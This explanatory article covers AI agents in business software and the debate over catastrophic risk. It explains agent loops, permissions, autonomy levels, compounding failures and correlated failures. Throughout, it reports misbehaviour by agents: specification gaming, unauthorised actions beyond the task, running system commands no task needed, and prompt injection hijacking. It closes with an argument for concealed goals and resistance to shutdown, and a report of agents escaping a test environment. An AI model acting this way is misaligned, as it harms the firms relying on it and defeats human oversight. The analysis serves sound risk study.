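# AI agents in business software and the concern about catastrophic risk

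## What an AI agent in business software is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by using software tools. In business software, these are mostly tools that employees already use, such as the customer database, the payment system, the shared mailbox and the code repository. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled meaning. It loosely describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. OpenAI says in its tutorial *Building agents* that a system that only answers questions becomes an agent when it can act through other systems.

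Companies now let AI agents issue refunds, change records, run code and spend money. Some researchers and officials fear that the same design, with more capable models and wider access, could contribute to a catastrophe. People disagree about how much that fear applies to ordinary office products, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how those products work.

### One complaint, handled twice

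Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $64 back. If the shop uses a chatbot, the model drafts an apology and offers a refund. An employee then opens her account, checks that she bought the kettle, corrects the draft and issues the refund. If the model makes up a 90-day returns policy, the mistake reaches the customer only if the employee approves it.

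Another shop uses an agent. The model receives the same message, but the software around it can also look up orders, read delivery records, send email and move money. The agent finds the order, compares the claim with the returns policy, refunds the $64 and emails the customer to confirm. No employee sees the case. This is a fairly typical job for an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit one, because such decisions involve exceptions and context that older software handled badly.

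### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), explains how the company's coding agent, Codex, works, and the same pattern serves for refunds. The harness, which is the software that gives the model instructions, context and tools, first assembles a prompt. For the kettle refund, the prompt would contain the shop's instructions, a list of available tools with the form each request must take, and the customer's message. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to other software such as "look up order 4471". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

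The kettle case might take four rounds. The model requests the order and gets back a price and a delivery date. It requests the courier's record, which includes a note about a crushed box. It then requests a refund of $64, and the payment system returns a confirmation number. Next, it requests an email to the customer. Finally, it produces a closing message for the shop's log, and the loop stops. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. If the courier's record had shown a signature for an undamaged parcel, the model might have requested an email to the customer asking for a photograph instead.

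The model only produces text. The harness turns the model's requests into actions, so the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a natural place to log, check or block what an agent does. The loop has no set length. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message, enough to fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. When a Codex session grows past a set size, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and the agent continues from a condensed record of its earlier steps. Many agents also have memory that carries over between tasks. A shop might want its agent to remember that a customer has claimed three broken kettles this year. If that entry is wrong, the agent may keep relying on it long after the original source is gone.

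The refund call works only if the payment system accepts it. The agent needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves it may have access. Its permissions are what the system will then technically let it do. They might allow refunds up to $200 but no changes to bank details. Someone at the shop chose those limits or left the defaults in place.

### How an agent differs from conventional automation

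Shops automated refunds long before they used language models. A conventional program might refund any order under $30 that the courier has marked as damaged, and pass everything else to a person. Its designers fixed these steps in advance. Such a program can also use a language model, for instance to sort complaints by subject. In December 2024 the AI developer Anthropic proposed calling systems of that kind "workflows", because their models and tools follow predefined code paths, and keeping the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. Sellers of business software do not always make this distinction.

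OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, describes how an employee, a conventional program and an agent might handle a hypothetical invoice. Each can compare the invoice with the purchase order and submit it for payment, but they respond differently to an unexpected problem. In the example, the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and refers it to someone with authority. The conventional program stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps with the invoices, and pay for it.

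If a company asks an agent to process invoices and the agent also renews a vendor's contract, the renewal is an unauthorised action, meaning one outside the task the agent was given, whether or not its permissions allowed it. The renewal could still pass every technical check, with the vendor on the approved list and the amount within the limit. Conventional software has less trouble with this difference between task and permissions because the same rules usually define both. With an agent, a person states the task in ordinary language and an administrator sets the permissions elsewhere, often months earlier.

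One way companies narrow the gap is least privilege, the old security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives two everyday examples of breaking the rule: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

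A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. A harness does not automatically provide one, and a sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the tool that runs commands on the user's computer, but external tools that the user connects have to enforce their own limits.

A company can also add an approval step, where an action waits until a person or an independent check allows it. The shop could let its agent issue refunds of up to $100 and hold larger ones for a supervisor. An approval step controls only the action that is waiting for approval. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer files and drafts replies. A person who must approve each email can stop a bad one but cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive file or prevent the contents from leaking by another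 route.

### Degrees of autonomy

Vendors and critics both describe business agents as "semi-autonomous", a term that could cover almost anything from a spelling checker to an unattended trading system. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and to the car industry's levels for self-driving. For agents, it adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. Its running example is a research assistant, but the table applies the levels to the refund.

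| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises the account or suggests wording on request | Plans the work and makes every decision |
| 2 | Collaborator | Gathers the order history while the employee deals with the customer | Edit the plan or take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the case and asks how generous to be | Give feedback and pause the work, though perhaps not take it over |
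| 4 | Approver | Settles the case, stopping for large refunds or a missing password | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Settles every case | Read the log and switch the agent off |

The term "semi-autonomous" fits levels 2 to 4 reasonably well. The agent that refunded the kettle unaided was working at level 5 in that case, even if its owner would have had to approve a larger sum. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended if its job is simple enough.

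Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends heavily on the available tools. An agent with access to payroll, email and the customer database could do far more damage, even if it frequently stops to ask, than one that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. Judging an agent's risk therefore requires knowing its permissions as well as its level. Feng and colleagues also observe that level 4 and level 5 agents may carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a simple click to proceed.

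*Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several autonomy scales, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends on the scale. One definition in the comparison requires a system able to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and nothing on the market meets it. A shop could already build a narrow refund agent with no approval step, which would come close to full autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it.

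### From early software agents to business platforms

The word "agent" is much older than language models. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook applies it to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. In the 1990s, programmers built agents for work such as monitoring computer networks, and often programmed them with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In the 2010s, Siri and Alexa gave consumers assistants they could talk to, mostly using a fixed set of commands.

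AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the program had the model break the goal into smaller tasks, search the web, write files and prompt itself again. It attracted a great deal of attention but often repeated the same steps without making progress. Later that year, OpenAI and other developers made tool use more reliable by having models return their requests in a fixed format that ordinary software could execute.

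Business platforms followed in the autumn of 2024. Salesforce, whose software holds many companies' customer records, launched Agentforce. Microsoft introduced autonomous agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants, as well as ready-made agents for sales, service and finance. These products mattered more because they were on the platforms where customers already kept their records and permissions than because of any new model. The city of Kyle, Texas, put a Salesforce agent on its non-emergency enquiry service in March 2025.

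Coding and computer-use agents developed alongside them. In late 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. The company then released the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI released Operator, which worked through a web browser, in January 2025 and the command-line version of Codex that April. Feng and colleagues placed Operator at level 2 because its user could watch the work and take over.

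By 2026 the developers were claiming much more. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the most capable agents can reliably plan and execute long sequences of actions, keep memory across sessions and divide work among subordinate agents. Product documents are more modest and more informative. *Workspace agents security overview* describes the controls on agents that OpenAI sells to companies, whose staff can build them inside ChatGPT and connect them to other applications. Administrators decide which applications an agent may use and, where the application supports the distinction, whether it may only read data or also change it. They can also restrict the values that an action will accept, which in principle lets them cap refunds. Actions that change something require human approval by default, but the agent's builder can adjust how approval works. The product therefore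 starts at about level 4, and the customer partly decides its level after that.

Government security agencies are more cautious about agents than the companies selling them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and many finance departments would not describe their payment systems that way.

### What counts as catastrophic

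A mistaken refund costs the shop $64. The same mistake in ten thousand cases costs it $640,000, which might force a small firm to close. Catastrophic risk refers to far greater harm, on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control over AI.

California's legislators put figures on the idea in Senate Bill 53 (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, which regulates developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or deployment of such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

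- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Size alone does not make a failure catastrophic in the legal sense. If a pricing agent sold off a retailer's stock at a tenth of its value and lost $1.2 billion, the case would probably fall outside the definition, because setting a foolish price is not one of the things listed. If two thousand firms each lost $1 million through unrelated errors, the losses would not meet the definition either, because they would not come from a single incident. Nor would a case in which an agent escaped its user's control but did little damage.

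Legislators chose these thresholds, and much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns far larger harms, up to human extinction. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill puts the casualty threshold at 100. Unsupervised theft and cyberattack are the parts of the definition most relevant to business software, because a level 5 agent is designed to work without human intervention. But the act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. An agent always combines a model with other software, so after a disaster a court might have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the model and how much to the harness, tools and permissions around it.

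## How the ability to act adds risk

The theoretical case for worrying about agents starts with features present even in a task as small as the kettle refund. The agent affects the world without a person in between, works from a loosely stated goal, takes a series of steps, uses delegated authority, acts quickly, and leaves some doubt about who is responsible for the result.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, gave an early statement of the case. They declined to draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they named four characteristics and argued that a system has more agency the more it has of each, particularly in combination:

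- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person mediating or intervening;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

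Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so the researcher loses the chance to decide which papers matter. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not consider them agentic because the robots' actions affect only the product in front of them.

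*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopted the four characteristics almost unchanged. Other later work has mostly addressed authority, which the list omits. Authority covers whose access an agent uses and what happens when several agents' access combines.

### Direct effects

Human review stops some of a model's errors before they take effect. Suppose a shop's model gets 200 of every 10,000 refunds wrong, and an employee who checks its drafts catches four in five of those errors. The shop then issues 40 wrong refunds. If it removes the employee, it issues 200, although the model is no worse than before.

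The missing check matters more when nobody can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about handing tasks to AI agents, treats reversibility as one of the properties that should decide how tightly a company controls a task. A company can throw away a drafted email or remove a flag from a database entry, but it cannot recall an email that has reached a customer, and it may be unable to recover a deleted database or reverse a trade.

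### Underspecified goals

A manager tells an agent to get the number of open complaints below 50 by Friday. She means that it should resolve them. The agent could also meet the target by refunding everyone who complained, or by marking the complaints as closed.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this as specification gaming, in which a system finds an easier, unintended way to meet its objective. The fault lies in how people specified the task, so a learning algorithm that works perfectly can still produce it. Specification gaming is an everyday form of misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but even those agents can go wrong in this way.

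The manager could write out every step and exception, but then she would have written a conventional program. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents are valuable partly because they are free to choose a method, since a wider search may find a solution that no person would have found.

Agents can also pass a vague instruction along without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management theory the term "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that for a current model, this zone covers nearly any instruction that does not trip a safety rule. A support agent might ask a finance agent to settle a list of complaints, and the finance agent might pass the list to a payment agent. Each request may look unobjectionable to the agent that receives it, so the manager's vague sentence can lead to 300 payments.

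### Long chains of steps

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the four-step kettle refund works about 96% of the time, a 69-step job about half the time, and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Small differences in reliability can therefore decide whether a long job is worth handing over, even if they hardly show in a demonstration.

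Agents can often recover from a bad step. The formula assumes they can't, so it is a useful warning but a poor description of how agents fail. If the refund agent looks up order 4417 instead of 4471, the customer's name will not match and the agent can look again. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then go wrong for good, which raises its chance of completing the hundred-step job back to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with failed runs by a later model. The later model seemed much better at adapting to mistakes, while the earlier one was more likely to repeat an action that had failed.

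An agent's error has to be noticed before it can be repaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents recover in general, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job.

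The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, thought that early data fitted this assumption, with risk measured per minute that the work would take a person. At constant risk, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it rises, but its figures need care because it gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, whereas 0.61^8 is about 2%. Presumably the projection averages over cases whose reliability varies widely.

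Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains why it is hard to tell whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The risk then appears to fall with length even if it is constant within every task. Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. In his model, if the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. In an older set of test runs, five leading models succeeded twice at a task more often than they succeeded once at a task twice as long. This suggests either that the risk rises during a task or that the time a person needs is a poor measure of difficulty. In a newer set, the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human times.

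Some errors cannot be repaired. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name.

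Resetting an agent to an earlier point can cause it to pay someone twice, according to Wang and colleagues. Payment software commonly attaches a key to each request so that it can ignore duplicates. But a model writes a new request each time, perhaps with different wording, and the second version may not match the first key.

The success formula counts a double payment and a failed search each as one failure, but a company may care far more about the rare step it cannot undo. If one step in 10,000 does permanent damage, a 100-step job has about a 1% chance of causing such damage. A company that runs 10,000 of these jobs a year should expect about 100 cases of permanent damage, however well its agent fixes its other mistakes.

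### Delegated authority

AI agents act using someone else's access. Hardik Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network connections and system rights that happen to be present where an agent runs. Every tool the agent starts may inherit them, whether or not the task needs them. For example, if an office's AI assistant runs on company-wide credentials, a junior employee who cannot open the payroll files might get a summary of them by asking the assistant. This could happen without a break-in and with every system working as designed.

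An agent may also use more powerful tools than its task requires. Goel gave an agent tasks that required only reading and writing files, and in four of ten runs it ran system commands instead. Ten runs of one agent are too few to establish a rate, but they show why it matters which tools an agent can use.

### Gatekeeping and composition

Least privilege is applied to one user or program at a time. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that this misses two ways in which harmless permissions become dangerous together. In gatekeeping, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. In composition, permitted actions, or agents that can influence one another, together produce a result that nobody would have permitted.

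His formal version begins with the distance between two actions. It treats the company as a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, and so on down to individual resources such as a queue or a file. For actions a and b on different resources,

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The distance is greatest between distant parts of the firm. The other definitions build on it:

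- Agents U and V meet if U can write to a resource that V can read, or if the two can message each other.
- The influence potential Φ(U → V) is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read, provided they meet. If they exchange messages, it covers all the actions of both.
- The influence graph has an arrow from U to V if they meet and Φ(U → V) is at least θ, a threshold that the company chooses.
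- The effective autonomy of U is every action open to U or to any agent that U can reach by following arrows.
- Gates(U, V) holds if U has approval authority that can open a resource within V's scope of access.
- A group meets the collusion predicate if it contains two agents U and V for which Gates(U, V) holds and either agent can reach the other. It also does so if U can reach V and their effective autonomy touches, respectively, two areas that company policy keeps apart.

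A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a budget τ, the company has authorised every arrow, and no group of agents meets the collusion predicate. Agents can meet this predicate without intending anything.

In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can write wire transfers and write to a queue that authorises signing. An engineering agent can read that queue and a release manifest in the software build system. Approval in the queue can open the manifest. The agents meet because they share the queue. The smallest unit containing both the transfers and the manifest is the operations division, at depth 1. F is 1.75, so the influence potential is 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875. Parisel sets θ at that value, which gives an arrow from the finance agent to the engineering agent. He sets τ at 0.5, and both agents stay well within it.

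A reviewer who looked at either agent's permissions alone would probably pass them. The finance agent cannot open the manifest, but it can approve access to it and influence the agent that has that access. The pair therefore meets the collusion predicate, and the system fails.

An agent can also influence the agent that approves its requests. For example, an agent trying to get a refund approved might write the evidence that the approving agent reads.

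The finding depends heavily on the threshold θ. At θ = 0.25, the arrow would disappear and the system would pass this test. The model also doesn't account for timing, and it assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it. Parisel presents the model as a way to find combinations that deserve review. How often its warnings would be right is left to future work.

### Machine speed

Suppose a refund agent misreads a courier's new damage code at 6 p.m. on Friday and starts refunding undamaged orders at $64 each. An employee who made the same mistake would stop issuing refunds when they went home, but the agent, at 40 refunds an hour, would have paid out about $161,000 by 9 a.m. on Monday.

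Human supervision does not speed up to match the agents. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to ask how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the task, and oversight to be more expensive where mistakes matter more.

Small decisions can also add up when an agent makes many of them quickly. Chan and colleagues warn of delayed harm from actions that each look trivial, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. An agent that sets prices could do harm in the same way, although the rent-setting algorithm was not an agent of the kind described here.

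### Unclear accountability

If the refund agent pays $6,400 instead of $64, the shop might blame the model's developer, the seller of the harness, the administrator who set no limit or the employee who wrote the instructions. Uncertainty about who is responsible adds risk before anything goes wrong, because a party that expects someone else to bear the loss has less reason to pay for prevention. Chains of agents make this problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues note that a company may have a contract with the supplier of one agent but none with the supplier of the next agent in the chain, and may be unable to monitor that next agent's work.

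Chan and colleagues insist that calling software agentic does not shift responsibility onto it. They compare the company that deploys it to an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Timaite and Castelle criticise their approach in *Agents without Agency* (2025). In their view, agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings, and software cannot have more or less of it. They argue that talk of "increasing agency" suits companies that may later want to blame an opaque model for what their products did.

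This is a fair warning about vocabulary, but most of the mechanisms don't depend on what the software is called. The shop's system, for example, either has a person check a payment before it goes out or it doesn't. The criticism has more force against goal-directedness, which Chan and colleagues define by how a system appears to act.

### The comparison with employees and scripts

Companies already give payment authority to fallible employees and run scripts that move money overnight, so a sceptic could say that agents bring only familiar risks. Goel's analysis gives this view some support, because he traces many of the dangers to excessive privileges and exposed credentials rather than to new kinds of vulnerability.

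Direct effects and machine speed are not, on their own, new with AI agents, since scripts have long acted quickly and without supervision. Delegated authority is also old. Auditors would recognize the risk of gatekeeping, because they already prevent one clerk from both requesting and approving a payment.

Underspecified goals are the strongest reason to think that the ability to act adds risk. An employee, unlike a script, can interpret vague instructions, but works slowly, has some knowledge of what the company would never want, and has a job to lose. An agent can interpret such instructions at the speed of a script, without anyone watching. Speed and direct effects therefore add to the risk when they are combined with this discretion.

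When an agent's long chain of actions fails partway, some of its effects can remain. Engineers have good methods for recovering from failures in conventional software, but Wang and colleagues explain that those methods assume a repeated request will be identical to the original and an intact record will be correct. The second assumption can fail for an agent because its memory can be intact but wrong.

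Companies also delegate authority in a less familiar way when they have agents check one another. They separate duties partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two agents that run on the same model may well do so. The problem can extend to every firm using that model.

Accountability for an agent's actions remains unclear mainly because of gaps in contracts and law. A company cannot discipline a model as it can an employee, but courts and legislators could hold the company responsible for the actions of both.

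In some respects, agents pose less risk than human employees. An agent has no personal debts that could motivate theft or fraud. A harness can log its every tool call, and an administrator can revoke its credentials within seconds, whereas a salesman who leaves a company still remembers the customer list.

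## The argument from business agents to catastrophe

A refund agent that misreads a courier's codes can ruin a shop, but it cannot kill fifty people. To argue that such an agent could lead to catastrophe, writers must also assume something else, such as a more capable model, wider access, a great many copies, or fewer people able to step in. Their assumptions differ, which results in four largely separate arguments: attackers use or hijack agents, a single fault strikes many organisations at once, a misaligned agent has privileged access, or people become so dependent on agents that they can no longer intervene.

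Each of the four arguments depends on several claims all being true. It can therefore be wrong even if every claim is plausible, just as an agent can fail at a long job made up of fairly reliable steps. But a catastrophe would require only one of the four arguments to be right.

### Agents as a means of attack

An attacker can build an agent on a model that anyone can rent or download, or take over an agent that a company has already connected to its own systems. For either to end in catastrophe, the agent must do enough of the work that the attacker can go after many targets at once. Defences must then fail at many of those targets, or at one critical target, such as a power grid. Finally, the damage must spread faster than people can repair it.

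Business software matters most to the hijacking version of the argument. The usual method is prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Dom Selvon of the consultancy Valliance warns that companies give agents real credentials and then have them read email, documents and websites that anyone can write to. An attacker who hijacks the shop's refund agent can do whatever its permissions allow, which is serious for the shop but limits the harm to that one business.

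Few people dispute that agents make crime easier. Mark Molyneux of the data-protection company Commvault told ITPro that an agent could pick out a victim's most valuable records almost immediately, and that AI can find software weaknesses much faster than the weeks or months it once took.

It is less clear whether defences would fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the main protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter or a secure browser can still stop the fraud. They also expected AI to help defenders, who can use it to search their own software for weaknesses before attackers do.

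Kapoor and Narayanan have since become more worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call cyberattack an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously. They think it plausible, but not certain, that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they admit that they underestimated how quickly cyber capabilities could improve.

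The step from a cyberattack to mass casualties is harder to support. Molyneux points to the physical barriers between generating an instruction and carrying it out, and says an agent cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon. This is a good answer for nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring for water treatment or hospital equipment, where software already controls the machinery.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Business agents add little to that risk because someone planning a biological attack mainly needs knowledge and materials. A chatbot might supply the knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor would focus defences on the purchase and screening of the materials. For office products, the attack route to catastrophe therefore mostly involves cyberattack and theft.

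Three measurements would be more useful than a count of attempted attacks: how much of the work human attackers still do, how often agents defeat well-maintained systems, and how long victims take to recover.

### One fault in many firms

The best models are so expensive to train that few developers can make them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect that many agents will run on a small number of similar models if current trends continue. These agents would then have the same security weaknesses and fail in the same ways.

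This problem does not show up in averages. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious agent failure on any given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, most days bring none, one or two, and ten or more firms would fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they are simultaneous, no firm fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

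Real firms would probably fall between these extremes. The middle column below assumes that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a cause that affects every firm.

| | Independent failures | One-tenth shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 41% | 99.9% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| How often all 1,000 fail together | Effectively never | Every 27 years | Every 2.7 years |

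For n firms, each with a daily failure chance p, the variance of the daily number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With 1,000 firms, the formula multiplies ρ by 999, so even a small correlation matters. In the middle column ρ is about 0.1, which raises the variance roughly a hundredfold. A manager who studies only her own firm's record would find the same 1-in-1,000 risk in every column.

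If each failure costs $2 million, the average loss is $2 million a day in all three cases, but a day on which every firm fails costs $2 billion. The true cost of that day could be much higher because the firms cannot cover for one another. If outside specialists can restore 20 firms a day, they would fix an ordinary day's failures by the evening but need 50 days to restore all 1,000 firms.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that firms using the same model will fail together. Their agents have different instructions, tools and permissions. A flaw that makes a model give excessive refunds does nothing at a firm whose agent only reads invoices, and a $200 refund cap limits the damage at other firms. A change that reaches every customer at once is more worrying. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a developer's update that accidentally connects or disconnects a vast number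 of agents.

A deliberate attack might also spread on its own. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others on networks of up to a million agents, in which one doctored image set off malicious instructions that passed from agent to agent in their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled each round, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million. But agents in separate firms differ more than copies in an experiment, and many never exchange messages.

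Ordinary errors can build up in a network too. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is obsolete and some of the rewrites were supposed to be humorous, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's agents. But the average loss was only about 6% per rewrite, which might have seemed acceptable to someone checking a single step. Hammond and colleagues conclude that testing agents one at a time is not enough, because a system that works as intended locally can still contribute to serious harm globally.

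Not everyone regards this as a separate danger. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, called systems of many agents "more a catalyst of other risks". Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the argument. They wrote in 2025 that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophically widespread data loss, but they considered the concentration of power the bigger problem and proposed decentralisation.

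Proponents also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. An exchange can halt trading because all its trades pass through it. Nobody is in a similar position to stop the refund agents of a thousand firms, except perhaps the developer of the model they run on.

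Better evidence would start with a record of which firms use which models and for what. Researchers could then introduce the same fault into many differently configured agents and count how many fail. Firms could also test how quickly they can move the work to another model or to people.

### A misaligned agent with privileged access

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the most far-reaching argument. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do almost any task better than people. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

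1. Training gives an agent goals that its developers did not intend.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays in operation and gains resources.
3. While the agent is weaker than the people around it, concealing its goals serves it better than open conflict.
4. The agent acquires enough skill and access to prevent people from switching it off.
5. People cannot regain control.

By delegating work to AI agents, businesses could give them the access needed to cause a catastrophe. An AI developer might have an agent work on the code that trains and monitors later models, and a power company might let one operate its controls. In either case, the agent would start with privileges that an outside attacker would have to steal.

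The agent that closes complaints without resolving them is a familiar kind of misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler kind, goal misgeneralisation, in which the developers specify the right goal but the agent learns a different one that happened to fit its training. If every satisfied customer in the training examples received a refund, the agent may learn to give refunds instead of satisfying customers. Nobody would notice until a customer wanted a replacement rather than a refund.

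The claim about self-preservation is more contested. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an agent able to seize control of its reward mechanism would maximise its reward by doing so and preserving itself. But a model trained with rewards need not become a perfect reward maximiser. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in open-ended settings, agents that pursue a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous.

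Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned agent would ever get important work. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything consequential. Bengio and colleagues have an answer, which is that an agent that conceals its goals would behave well until it had the access it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

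The dispute changed in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). He called this a significant loss of control and thought similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

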